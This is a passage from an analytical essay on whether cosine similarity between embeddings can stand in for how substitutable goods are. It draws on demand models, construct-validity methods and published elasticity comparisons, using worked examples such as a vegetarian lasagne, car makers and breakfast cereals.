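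Pellegrino shows that giving all characteristics equal weight in the derivation is only a choice of units. If one characteristic matters more than the others, we can measure it in smaller units, which makes its entries larger, until equal weights are correct. We can also redefine a unit of each good so that its vector has length 1. The formula then requires the cosines of these rescaled vectors. But the units of an embedding come from the model that produced it, and nobody has rescaled them to fit what people value. A service that swaps one item for another also can't redefine the size of an item. The DoorDash customers who wanted 12 cans of cola would not have been happy with one can, even if its description matched closely.

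### From quantities to prices

Pellegrino's formula describes how the price of one good responds to the quantity of another. Cross-price elasticities describe the opposite, how quantities respond to prices. To get them, we have to solve the equation for q:

q = (I + M)⁻¹ (b − p)

Each entry of the inverse matrix depends on all the goods, so the effect of one good's price on another's sales depends on what else is for sale. Suppose a café sells coffee and hot chocolate, with a cosine of 0.25 and α = 0.8. If the price of coffee rises by 1, coffee sales fall by 1.04 and hot chocolate sales rise by 0.21, so the two are substitutes. Now add mocha, which has a cosine of 0.75 with each of them. The same price rise reduces coffee sales by 1.67 and increases mocha sales by 1.25, but hot chocolate sales fall by 0.42. Customers replace their coffee with mocha, which gives them so much chocolate that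 they want less hot chocolate. Coffee and hot chocolate are now complements, although their cosine is still 0.25.

Loseto (2024), in *Network Games of Imperfect Competition*, works out the general rule. His consumers have preferences of almost the same form, except that they differ from one another. The effect of good l's price on the sales of good j is proportional to

θ_jl = x_j′ Ω⁻¹ x_l, where Ω = (1/η) I + X′X

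X is the table of every product's characteristics, with one product per row, and η sets how much the shared characteristics matter. θ is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. So the cross-price effect follows a weighted scalar product, and the weights depend on all the products. If the columns of X are perpendicular, the weight on characteristic k is 1/(1/η + λ_k), where λ_k is the sum of its squared values over all products. With η = 1, a characteristic with λ = 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with λ = 9 gets 0.1.

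A characteristic that varies more across the market thus counts for less. This makes sense if many products supply it, because customers who leave one product will spread across the others, and no single rival will gain much.

Loseto's and Pellegrino's models are consistent, since in both the plain scalar product determines how quantities affect prices. But a shop that has raised a price or run out of a product needs to know how quantities will change. That depends on weights that come from the other products on the shelf, and a score computed from two descriptions cannot include those weights.

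### The lasagne in numbers

The weights people put on characteristics can matter even more. In the example of the customer whose vegetarian lasagne has run out, each dish gets +1 or −1 for being pasta, being Italian and being free of meat. A replacement's score is the sum of its squared differences from the original, each multiplied by the customer's weight on that characteristic. Using this score as a measure of loss assumes that the dish they ordered is their ideal and that every departure from it hurts, much as ideal-point models assume about opinions. Here are the results for a customer who weights everything equally and for a vegetarian with weights of 1, 1 and 9.

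| Dish | Vector | Cosine with the order | Squared distance, equal weights | Squared distance, weights 1, 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian lasagne (the order) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beef lasagne | (1, 1, −1) | 1/3 | 4 | 36 |
| Vegetable curry | (−1, −1, 1) | −1/3 | 8 | 8 |

With equal weights, distance and cosine always rank vectors of equal length the same way. (Here the squared distance is 6 × (1 − cosine).) The beef lasagne ranks first on both. With the vegetarian's weights, the beef lasagne differs from the dish ordered by 2 on the characteristic with a weight of nine. This adds 9 × 2² = 36 to its squared distance, so the curry is much closer.

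Any weight on meat above 2 reverses the order, so the weight doesn't have to be close to 9. The threshold is 2 only because "pasta" and "Italian" carry almost the same information, which is counted twice. If we drop "Italian", the two dishes tie at equal weights. So the number of dimensions that represent a topic in an embedding acts as a weight on that topic, even if nobody chose that weight.

The cosine similarity between two goods' descriptions equals their substitutability only if the embedding encodes the attributes people value and weights them correctly. People must also share the same tastes, and the goods must be equal in quality, substitute equally well in both directions, and not be complements. Real goods can violate each of these conditions.

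### The embedding encodes what people value

If the menu just lists "lasagne", the text doesn't show whether the dish contains meat. Without the third entry, the vegetarian and beef lasagnes are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1 and no reweighting can separate them.

Christensen and Compiani treat embeddings as imperfect stand-ins for the true attributes. In their simulations, a mixed logit with poor stand-ins effectively discards them, and its predictions fall back fairly safely to those of the plain logit, which follow popularity. Cosine similarity alone has no such fallback because it uses no choice data, so it produces an equally definite ranking of the dishes even when the embedding doesn't capture the attributes that matter. Christensen and Compiani also provide a statistical test of whether a set of embeddings is good enough, but it too requires data on what people chose.

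### The weights are right

Training an embedding model can leave the weights undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a simple kind of recommender system, which learns a vector for each user and each item so that their scalar product predicts what the user will like. For example, if a user has the vector (3, 2) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3, the user becomes (1, 2) and the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.8. Rescaling the second entries this way instead would have made the cosine −0.8.

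If training rewards only accurate predictions, it can produce any of these versions. Steck and colleagues show that the cosines depend heavily on the method and on regularisation, the penalty that discourages large numbers during training, and that in some cases they are meaningless. This is the lasagne problem again, since stretching an axis by 3 is the same as giving it a weight of 9. Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because each layer may have its own regularisation.

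*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the ambiguity comes from the training, not the cosine. It arises when the training objective does not constrain the angles between vectors, and normalising the vectors removes it. This is a good answer for the many text models that developers train on cosines directly, by rewarding high values for texts with the same meaning. But it only establishes that the cosine has a definite value. That value reflects weights that were useful for recognising paraphrases, and the argument gives no reason to think that a vegetarian would use the same weights when judging substitutes.

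People's choices can supply better weights. Compiani and colleagues reduced their book embeddings to six principal components, directions ordered by how much the books differ along them, and used a mixed logit to select those along which readers' tastes varied. With embeddings of the plot descriptions, the best-fitting model used the first and fifth components. It left out the second, third and fourth, even though the descriptions differed more along those than along the fifth.

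### Tastes are shared

Even well-estimated weights can be wrong for an individual. Suppose half the customers give meat a weight of 9, and the other half, who just felt like pasta, give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 5, so the average squared distance is 20 for the beef lasagne and 8 for the curry. A service that uses the average will offer everyone the curry, although the half who felt like pasta would have preferred the beef lasagne.

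Differences in taste are less of a problem when the aim is to predict the behaviour of a whole market. In a mixed logit, similar goods are substitutes because tastes differ, and if everyone had the same tastes the model would reduce to the plain logit. A single set of taste variances may describe the market well, although, like an average diversion ratio, it can predict a particular customer's choices poorly.

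### Quality is equal

Two kitchens may sell a vegetarian lasagne under the same description, but one may burn it. If a customer would pay £12 for the good one and £7 for the burnt one, getting the burnt one instead loses them £5 of value, even though the descriptions have a cosine similarity of 1. Pellegrino's equation accounts for this difference through b, which is separate from the cosines and which he interprets as a measure of quality, but a similarity score has no equivalent.

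Adding quality to the vector as another attribute does not solve the problem, because no replacement can score higher than the original. A dish that is one step better than the original can score the same as one that is one step worse.

### Substitution is symmetric

The cosine between two goods is the same in both directions, and so are the entries of Σ and M. In Pellegrino's system, raising the price of coffee by £1 changes mocha sales by as much as raising the price of mocha by £1 changes coffee sales. Diversion ratios generally aren't symmetric, because they divide by the number of customers a good loses. In the delivery app, under the plain logit, 50% of the curry's customers switched to pizza, but only 33% of pizza's customers would switch to the curry.

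Even judgements of likeness may not be symmetric. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. He argued that we compare the less prominent thing to the more prominent one, just as we say that an ellipse is like a circle. In place of distances, he proposed to count features:

S(a, b) = t × f(features of both) − u × f(features of a only) − v × f(features of b only)

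Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and t, u and v are weights that can change with the task. If u and v differ, S(a, b) and S(b, a) can differ too. Researchers dispute how often such asymmetries appear in people's ratings, but the formula suits substitution well because people usually mind losing a feature more than gaining one.

Suppose one hotel room comes with breakfast and a sea view, and another with breakfast only. Let each feature count for 1, with weights of t = 1 for shared features, u = 1 for features the guest loses and v = 0.2 for features they didn't ask for. Moving from the better room to the plainer one scores 1 − 1 = 0, while moving the other way scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), the cosine is 0.71 in both directions.

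Tversky also questioned whether two things that are each similar to a third must be fairly similar to each other, as they would be if similarity worked like distance. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica is not at all similar to Russia. Cosine similarity cannot fully represent this case, because if the cosine is 0.9 for Jamaica and Cuba and 0.9 for Cuba and Russia, it must be at least 0.62 for Jamaica and Russia. Substitutes raise the same problem because people accept them for different reasons. Someone who wants pasta might accept a beef lasagne in place of a vegetarian one, and someone who avoids meat might accept a meatless curry, but few people would regard the beef lasagne and the curry as interchangeable.

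### Complements are excluded

In Pellegrino's equation, a printer and its ink would need a negative cosine for a larger supply of ink to raise the price people would pay for a printer. His cosines are never negative, because every good supplies a positive amount of each shared characteristic. Text embeddings can have negative cosines, but a printer and its cartridge are unlikely to, since their descriptions share a brand, a model number and much of their vocabulary. Even a cosine of 0 would only treat them as unrelated. The score may therefore have the wrong sign, and a store that relies on it may offer ink to a customer whose chosen printer is out of stock.

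A shop with purchase records can remove many of these pairs beforehand by checking which items are bought together, as Walmart does. That doesn't help with pairs like coffee and hot chocolate, which are substitutes on one menu and complements on another. A filter built on last year's sales could be out of date once a café starts selling mocha, which combines the two.

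## Turning construct validity into a test plan

Few teams could check the conditions in the last section one by one, because they would have to know which attributes each person values and how much. A team that knew this could work out the value of a substitute without an embedding. Teams can instead treat similarity as a measuring instrument of unknown quality and test how it behaves. They have no perfect measure of value to compare it with, since second choices, compensating payments and satisfaction ratings all have gaps.

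### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to deal with it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. In the paper's example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist calls the test a measure of anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. The two explanations lead to different predictions, since ambition gives no reason to sweat over a threat to one's finances. So the psychologist writes down a network of predictions, including correlations that should be close to zero, and checks as many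 as possible.

When a similarity score correlates with customers' choices, factors such as popularity, brand or topic could also explain the correlation. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two general ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it should measure, as when a menu doesn't mention meat, or it can pick up something irrelevant, such as shared wording. Messick also argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Evidence that cosines rank dishes correctly therefore doesn't justify using cosines to set refunds.

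Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems that score people, such as by a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses their criteria to examine language models that act as judges. The closest work on embeddings is *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), in which Li, Yu and colleagues object to researchers relabelling cosine distance as "novelty" or "creativity" without enough evidence. They reviewed 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts. Eleven fully documented their measure's reliability, but only one fully showed that its measure agreed with an independent one, and none fully ruled out that the measure was picking up something else. These counts are rough because they depend on what Li and colleagues judged to be full evidence.

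### Six questions about similarity and value

Authors divide the criteria for construct validity differently, but most of the criteria translate into six questions about similarity. One is whether the embedding contains the attributes people care about, which psychologists call content validity. To find out, a delivery service can ask customers what would make them refuse a replacement, then edit product descriptions to change one of those attributes at a time. If replacing beef with lentils changes the cosine similarity less than replacing "tasty" with "delicious", the embedding gives meat too little weight.

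Experts can also show which distinctions an embedding misses. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) had experts arrange 20 statements at a time on a canvas, with similar ones close together. Six people did this for Danish policy problems and another six for US government uses of AI. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best of 32 embedding models agreed with the experts 0.16 to 0.27 less than the experts agreed with each other. For example, the experts placed a complaint about central regulation closer to one about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law than to "social inequality and polarisation", while the best model did the opposite. The exercise tested only similarity, so an embedding could match the experts and still be a poor guide to how much people value substitutes.

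Convergence means that similarity agrees with independent measures of value. The best check uses two measures with different weaknesses, such as second choices and compensating payments from the same customers. Ratings from people who have only read the two descriptions are weaker evidence, because these people may be judging similarity rather than value. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with another unvalidated measure can give a false sense of security. For example, two risk scores that both treat arrests as crimes will probably agree, whatever crimes people committed. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) extends the warning to human labels, which a language model can match without measuring the intended concept.

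Discrimination means that the score stays low when two texts share only their topic or wording. Li and colleagues show why this is difficult. Suppose that each embedding has a part c for what we want to measure and a separate part z for everything else. Then

cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

If c has length 1 and z has length 3, the denominator is 10. Two texts with the same z but opposite c have a cosine of (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. Two texts with the same c but unrelated (perpendicular) z have a cosine of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. To test whether topic outweighs value in this way, researchers need pairs that match in topic but differ in value, and pairs that match in value but differ in topic.

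The prediction test uses records of real stock-outs to check whether similarity scores the team computed beforehand predict what people do when an option disappears. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from the usual test in machine learning, which checks a model on held-back examples of the same kind as its training data. If a team has tuned its embeddings on thumbs-up ratings, predicting more of those ratings shows little about value, but predicting which customers ask for a refund would show more.

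A stable measure gives nearly the same scores after small changes that shouldn't matter, such as switching to a closely related embedding model. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, a jump that reflects the score's instability more than any change in the teaching. Li and colleagues recommend a statistic that penalises shifts in level, since an ordinary correlation ignores them. In the deliberative poll, adding 0.2 to all of Ben's cosines changed the verdict on the slate, even though the new cosines have a correlation of exactly 1 with the old ones.

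The score's relationship to value should also hold across people and domains. A team can check this by repeating the other tests separately for vegetarians and meat-eaters, or for groceries and policy questions. Rystrøm and colleagues found that their best model matched the experts slightly better on some political parties' statements than on others', with a gap of up to 0.07.

Finally, a score can stop being accurate once people or machines try to raise it. Jacobs and Wallach describe how teachers began teaching to the test once schools used test scores to judge them. Cronbach and Meehl report a check from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and their schoolwork, the test measures something real, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. For similarity, we can optimise a system to produce high-scoring outcomes and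 ask people to rate outcomes from before and after the optimisation. If similarity rises and the ratings don't, the score fails this check.

Messick adds that a bad consequence counts against a score only if a flaw in the score caused it. Suppose vegetarians keep getting poor replacements. This counts against the score if the kitchen has a good meatless curry and the embedding ranks it below the beef lasagne, but not if the kitchen has no other meatless dishes.

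### Separating value from topic

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a way to test convergence and discrimination together. Campbell and Fiske observed that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, presumably because raters who liked a teacher gave high marks for everything. To separate the two effects, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

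Here the traits are value and topic, and the methods are embeddings and human ratings. The test uses several hundred pairs of questions from a deliberative poll, each pairing a participant's own question with someone else's. The embedding score for value is the cosine similarity between the two full questions, and the score for topic is the cosine similarity between short labels an editor wrote for them, such as "carbon tax". Each participant rates how much they would value an answer to the other question and how close its topic is to theirs.

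All the numbers in the two tables below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, or how well a measure's results agree when it is repeated. The first table supports the proxy.

| | Value, embedding | Topic, embedding | Value, human | Topic, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, embedding | (0.90) | | | |
| Topic, embedding | 0.40 | (0.90) | | |
| Value, human | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
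| Topic, human | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The two measures of value have a correlation of 0.60, and the two measures of topic 0.65. Campbell and Fiske require these figures to be well above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.25 and 0.20. A harder requirement is that they exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.40 and 0.35. The table passes on every count. (Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to be related in the same pattern under every method, but this requires at least three traits.)

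In the second table, similarity mostly measures topic.

| | Value, embedding | Topic, embedding | Value, human | Topic, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, embedding | (0.90) | | | |
| Topic, embedding | 0.85 | (0.90) | | |
| Value, human | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Topic, human | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The supposed value score is nearly interchangeable with the embedding score for topic. The two correlate at 0.85, almost as high as the value score's own reliability, and the value score correlates at 0.70 with human ratings of topic. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) treats high correlations of this kind as a sign of contamination. A team that looked only at the correlation between the two measures of value could miss this problem, because many researchers would call that correlation, 0.45, respectable.

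The 0.45 arises because participants tend to value questions on their own topic. We can remove this effect by calculating the correlation between the embedding score and human ratings of value with the topic rating held fixed:

(r_EV − r_ET × r_VT) / √((1 − r_ET²)(1 − r_VT²))

E is the embedding score for value, V is the human rating of value, and T is the human rating of topic. For the second table, the formula gives (0.45 − 0.70 × 0.50) / √(0.51 × 0.75) = 0.16. For the first table, it gives 0.57, so the score there contains information about value beyond what topic accounts for.

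Campbell and Fiske caution that such a table can only distinguish a trait from the other traits in it. A score that passes this test might still measure the question's length or politeness, so a real study should include the most plausible rival traits in its table. Researchers should also expect disappointing results, because in the tables Campbell and Fiske assembled from published psychology, the method usually influenced scores more than the trait did.

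Sometimes a rival explanation can predict a score well without undermining it. Li and colleagues applied their own tests to a score for gratitude in online comments and found that a model of the comments' vocabulary could explain 78% of its variation. They call the score largely recoverable from nuisance features. But people express gratitude with words like "thanks", so some of that vocabulary is part of what the score should measure. Adding the score to the vocabulary model also improved predictions of the human labels.

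### How high a correlation can go

Even a perfect proxy would not have a correlation of 1 with human ratings, because people's ratings contain random error. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they don't affect the covariance, but they do make both measures more spread out. Therefore

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

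With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the highest possible observed correlation is √0.72, or about 0.85. The observed 0.60 in the first table thus corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.71.

The ceiling is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. An embedding model usually gives the same output when run twice on the same text, which would suggest a reliability of 1, so it is better to vary the wording or the model. For human ratings of value, researchers should ask the same person twice, some time apart. Agreement between people is a suitable measure of reliability for topic ratings but not for value ratings, because two people who value a question differently may both be right.

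A score can agree with people more closely than two people agree with each other. If two raters correlate at only 0.5 because each makes random errors, an error-free score could correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them. So an embedding that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may still have room to improve.

Measurement error also makes it harder to rule out topic, because controlling for an imperfect topic rating removes only part of topic's effect. Correcting for the rating's reliability of 0.80 reduces the second table's figure from 0.16 to 0.02, which almost eliminates the apparent link with value. The first table's figure barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56.

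### Deciding what counts as failure

Cronbach and Meehl, like Jacobs and Wallach, regard validity as a matter of degree. But a team has to decide whether to use a score, so it needs to specify which results would rule out using it. The following rules are one possible set for a delivery service that wants to rank replacements. The thresholds are illustrative, and a service that expects mistakes to have serious consequences should set stricter ones.

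| Criterion | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Content | Adding or removing meat changes the cosine less than harmless rewording does |
| Convergence | The correlation with customers' valuations is less than half the ceiling |
| Discrimination | The correlation with value is no higher than the correlation with topic |
| Prediction | Similarity identifies second choices no better than a list of bestsellers |
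| Stability | Similarity does worse than the bestseller list for any group that makes up 5% of customers |
| Consequences | Optimising for similarity raises the scores but not customers' ratings |

The second table above would pass the convergence rule, since 0.45 is just over half of 0.85, but fail on discrimination. In a large sample even a correlation of 0.05 can be statistically significant, so significance alone is not enough to pass.

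The team should fix these rules before it sees the results, because a bad result is easy to explain away. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, it may mean that the score is wrong, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment was a poor test. A team that has already built its product around similarity will be tempted to blame the experiment. It can also keep trying new combinations until one passes. With eight versions of the embedding and three measures of value, there are 24 correlations to choose from. If each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, independently of the others, at least one would pass 71% of the time. (The true figure would be lower, since the versions resemble each other.)

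A team may learn from a failure and change the score. Cronbach and Meehl allow this, but they insist on testing the new version with fresh data. Until then, they would treat a negative result from a sound study as a reason not to use the score.

### Does a proxy have to measure anything?

A business could arguably skip all this. A delivery service wants customers to accept its replacements, and if similarity predicts acceptance, it hardly matters what similarity measures. Cronbach and Meehl accept this reasoning in some cases. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can arrange blocks may still sensibly use a block test if it predicts how well they will do the job.

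A correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Suppose 80% of the people who order vegetarian lasagne in one city also eat meat and would accept the beef version. Offering them the beef version, which is the most similar dish by cosine, works 80% of the time. In a city where only 30% of them eat meat, the same offer works 30% of the time, although the cosine is the same. A team could have predicted this drop if it knew that the score didn't account for whether a dish contains meat, but not from the first city's success rate alone.

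Jacobs and Wallach describe some risk models used in American health care that select patients for extra help by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs than equally sick patients with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

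A policy change can break a correlation even if the population stays the same. If restaurants learn that the app recommends dishes with similar descriptions, they can copy the wording of popular dishes without changing the food. Similarity then goes up, but customers are no more likely to enjoy the replacement.

A business could respond by monitoring its predictions and dropping the score when they get worse. This would work well for DoorDash, whose customers can rate suggestions as they go. Construct validity doesn't remove the need for monitoring, since Messick regards it as a continuing empirical question whether a score keeps its meaning in new groups and settings. But monitoring requires observable outcomes, and the organisers of a deliberative poll may never learn how much participants would have valued the questions that nobody asked. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes throughout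 training, so the system can soon produce outputs quite unlike those on which its developers measured the correlation.

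## Checking similarity against measured elasticities

Elasticities come from prices and sales, so they give an independent check on similarity. One research project has made this check using the text of company filings, and another using people's judgements of breakfast cereals.

### Counting words in company filings

Public companies in the US file an annual report called a 10-K, which begins with a long description of what they sell. Hoberg and Phillips (2016), in *Text-Based Network Industries and Endogenous Product Differentiation*, used these descriptions to measure how similar each pair of companies' products are. They kept only nouns and proper nouns, and dropped place names and any word that more than a quarter of companies use. This left 61,146 words. As Pellegrino describes the method, each company has a vector that counts how often each of these words appears in its description.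 The similarity between two companies is the cosine of their vectors.

These vectors are cruder than embeddings because no model has learned which words have similar meanings. If one company writes "cars" and another writes "automobiles", the words add nothing to the cosine. And since the vectors consist mostly of nouns, they capture the type of product better than its quality or price. Most pairs of companies share almost no vocabulary. Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, put the average cosine for 2021 at 0.017.

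The filings have one advantage over product descriptions in a shop, because executives are legally liable for misrepresenting their company in a 10-K and so have little freedom to copy a rival's wording.

Hoberg and Phillips checked their scores against the rivals that companies themselves name. They used the cosines to give each company its own list of competitors, and these lists matched the named rivals better than the standard industry codes did. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because the standard codes group companies by how they make things, not by what buyers would accept instead. A company's managers are also responsible for both its product description and its list of rivals, so the two may agree because they reflect the managers' view of their market.

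A list of rivals also doesn't show how many customers would switch. Ederer and Pellegrino therefore treat this check as support for the ranking of the scores, and use elasticities to show that the sizes of the scores are meaningful too.

### Turning cosines into elasticities

In Pellegrino's demand system, each extra unit of one good lowers the price of another by α times the cosine between them. Getting elasticities from this requires a value for α and a price and quantity for every company. Company accounts contain only revenues and costs, so Pellegrino works out the rest by assuming that companies maximise their profits. In the model's units, the most profitable quantity q equals the gap between the price p and the cost c of making one more unit. Gross profit, which is revenue minus variable costs, is then

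(p − c) × q = q²

A company with a revenue of 100 and a gross profit of 25 thus has a quantity of 5 and a price of 20.

To set α, Pellegrino needed a pair of companies for which there was already an estimate of how one's quantity affects the other's price. He used Kellogg's and Quaker Oats, because only the study of cereals reported enough elasticities to work this out. If a 1% rise in Quaker's quantity changes Kellogg's price by e per cent, the model implies

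e = −α × cos × (Quaker's quantity / Kellogg's price)

α is the only unknown here. Combining the estimates for both directions gives α = 0.12, which Pellegrino uses for every pair of public companies in the US.

### The comparison

The measured elasticities come from Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) on cars, Nevo (2001) on breakfast cereals and Goeree (2008) on personal computers. Pellegrino matched 110 product-level elasticities to seven companies and combined them into 17 company-level elasticities. Seven of these are own-price elasticities, and the other ten are cross-price elasticities for five pairs of rivals, in both directions. Here is a selection.

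| Demand for | Price of | Measured | From text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Ford | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| Ford | General Motors | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Ford | Toyota | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| General Motors | Toyota | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Kellogg's | Quaker Oats | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Dell | Apple | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| Ford | Ford | −4.320 | −5.197 |
| Kellogg's | Kellogg's | −3.231 | −1.770 |
| Apple | Apple | −11.979 | −8.945 |

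These numbers are from the 2023 working paper. Pellegrino published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, and the numbers appear not to have changed. Ederer and Pellegrino reprint the table with all 17 rows the same, citing the published version, and still use 0.12 for α.

All 17 signs are correct, and the text-based cross-price elasticities are between 0.6 and 2.4 times the measured ones. Pellegrino calls the accuracy striking. The correlation across the whole table is 0.99, but almost any sensible model would produce a high correlation here. Pellegrino points out that it mostly reflects the difference between large, negative own-price elasticities and small, positive cross-price elasticities.

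### How much the cosines contribute

The own-price elasticities depend very little on similarity. In the model, each one is

−(p / q) × m

where m summarises how similar the company is to all the others. When α is 0.12, m has to be between 1 and 1.14, whatever the cosines are. And p / q is just revenue divided by gross profit, so our company with a revenue of 100 and a gross profit of 25 has an own-price elasticity between −4 and about −4.5. Kellogg's has a low figure because its profit margins are high. These seven rows therefore test the accounts and the assumption that companies maximise profits much more than they test the cosines.

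Company size also affects the cross-price elasticities. The cosine is the same in both directions, so only revenue can make the two elasticities in a pair differ. General Motors and Ford had similar revenues, so the model gives them similar elasticities, 0.052 and 0.056. The measured elasticities are 0.065 and 0.034, a difference the model can't reproduce.

Still, the cosines do add some information. According to the measured elasticities, demand for General Motors cars responds about eight times as strongly to Ford's prices as to Toyota's. In the text-based elasticities, the ratio is about ten. If General Motors had been equally similar to both companies, the accounts alone would have given a ratio of only about 1.3.

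Pellegrino also runs a stricter test. He takes logarithms of the elasticities' absolute values, then removes the average differences between own-price and cross-price elasticities and between the three markets. The remaining correlation is 0.85. Size and profit margins could in principle explain this too, but we can check by giving all five pairs of rivals the same similarity and leaving the rest of the table unchanged. The correlation then falls to about 0.3, so most of the remaining fit seems to come from the text.

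There seems to be little published criticism of the table itself. In *Discussion*, a conference response to the paper, Olmstead-Rumsey (2021) suggested replacing the cosines in the model with standard industry codes to see how much the estimated costs of market power would change. For the companies in the table, that would be much like giving every pair the same similarity, since both companies in each pair are in the same industry.

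The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of comparisons. Cereals and computers provide only one pair of rivals each, so only cars allow a comparison between pairs in the same market. Semantic similarity ranks the three pairs of car makers correctly, with Ford and General Motors as the closest rivals and General Motors and Toyota as the most distant, but a random ranking would also be right one time in six.

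Pellegrino's other defence is that he did not fit the model to the elasticities in the table. He set α from the effect of quantities on prices, while the table shows the effect of prices on quantities, which depends on the cosines between all companies. This is a fair point about the cars and computers, but a weaker one about Kellogg's and Quaker Oats, because α comes from the same study's estimates for the same two companies.

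### Companies and their products

The close match in size is less impressive than it looks, because the measured figures are for individual products. Pellegrino chose companies that sell nearly a single kind of product, but a car maker still sells many models. The working paper takes the median elasticity between one company's products and another's, while Ederer and Pellegrino describe the figure as a weighted average. Either way, it measures the effect of changing the price of one typical model. If Ford raised the prices of ten models by 1%, and each rise increased sales of a General Motors model by 0.065%, that model's sales would increase by 0.65% in total.

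The text-based elasticities imply that if Ford raises all its prices slightly, General Motors gains sales worth only about 1% of what Ford loses. This diversion ratio is implausibly low for two of the largest car makers in the same market. Conlon and Mortimer's ratio for the Honda Accord and the Toyota Camry alone was 3.2%.

The likely explanation is that Pellegrino set α using elasticities between individual cereals, then compared the results with elasticities between individual cars and computers. The table is therefore better evidence about which companies are closer rivals than about how many customers would switch between them. (The dates don't match either. The text-based figures use filings from 1996 or 1997, but the study of cars appeared in 1995.)

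All the companies in the table are also close competitors, so it is unsurprising that the signs match, as Pellegrino acknowledges. The table doesn't show whether the cosines can distinguish substitutes from complements that share a vocabulary, such as cars and car parts. A stronger test would include such pairs and pairs of unrelated companies.

### Asking people which cereals are alike

Similarity scores can come from survey answers instead of text. Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2025), in *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, asked people to compare 86 breakfast cereals. Each page of their online survey showed one cereal next to eight others, and the respondent picked the two most similar to it. Each pick implies that the chosen cereal is closer to the first one than the six rejected cereals are, so a page yields 2 × 6 = 12 judgements. A respondent who completed all 20 pages provided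 240 judgements.

In a 2022 draft, Magnolfi and colleagues reported 107,820 judgements from 456 students at the University of Wisconsin and 220 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The two groups gave nearly the same results. The final sample had over 175,000 judgements, though the results had stabilized at around 100,000. Collecting about 54,000 of the judgements cost roughly $300 and took less than a day.

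An algorithm then gave each cereal a position in a six-dimensional space, so that the distances between cereals agreed with the judgements as well as possible. If d is the distance from cereal i to cereal j and D is the distance from i to cereal k, the probability that a person judges j to be closer to i is

K(d) / (K(d) + K(D)), where K(d) = (1 + d²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

The number ν controls how quickly K falls with distance. With ν = 1 and distances of 1 and 3, K is 0.5 and 0.1, so the probability is 0.83. The algorithm chooses the positions that make the actual answers most probable.

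The result is an embedding, but one based on people's judgements instead of text. It contains no information about what anyone prefers, since the survey never asked. Magnolfi and colleagues are clear that the distances "are not intended to be measures of substitution". They use supermarket sales from 2017 to find out how distance relates to substitution:

ln(q_j) = a_j + e_j ln(p_j) + [sum over k ≠ j of f(d_jk) × ln(p_k)]

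Here q_j and p_j are the quantity and price of cereal j, a_j is a constant and e_j is the own-price elasticity. The cross-price elasticity between cereals j and k is f(d_jk), which depends only on the distance between them. This restriction lets the team estimate the four coefficients of a cubic curve instead of 7,310 separate cross-price elasticities for the 86 cereals.

The estimated elasticity falls steadily with distance, from 0.12 for two cereals in the same position to 0.01 for the pair that is furthest apart. The curve would be flat or irregular if people's judgements of similarity had no connection with substitution, so its downward slope is good evidence that cereals people see as similar are closer substitutes.

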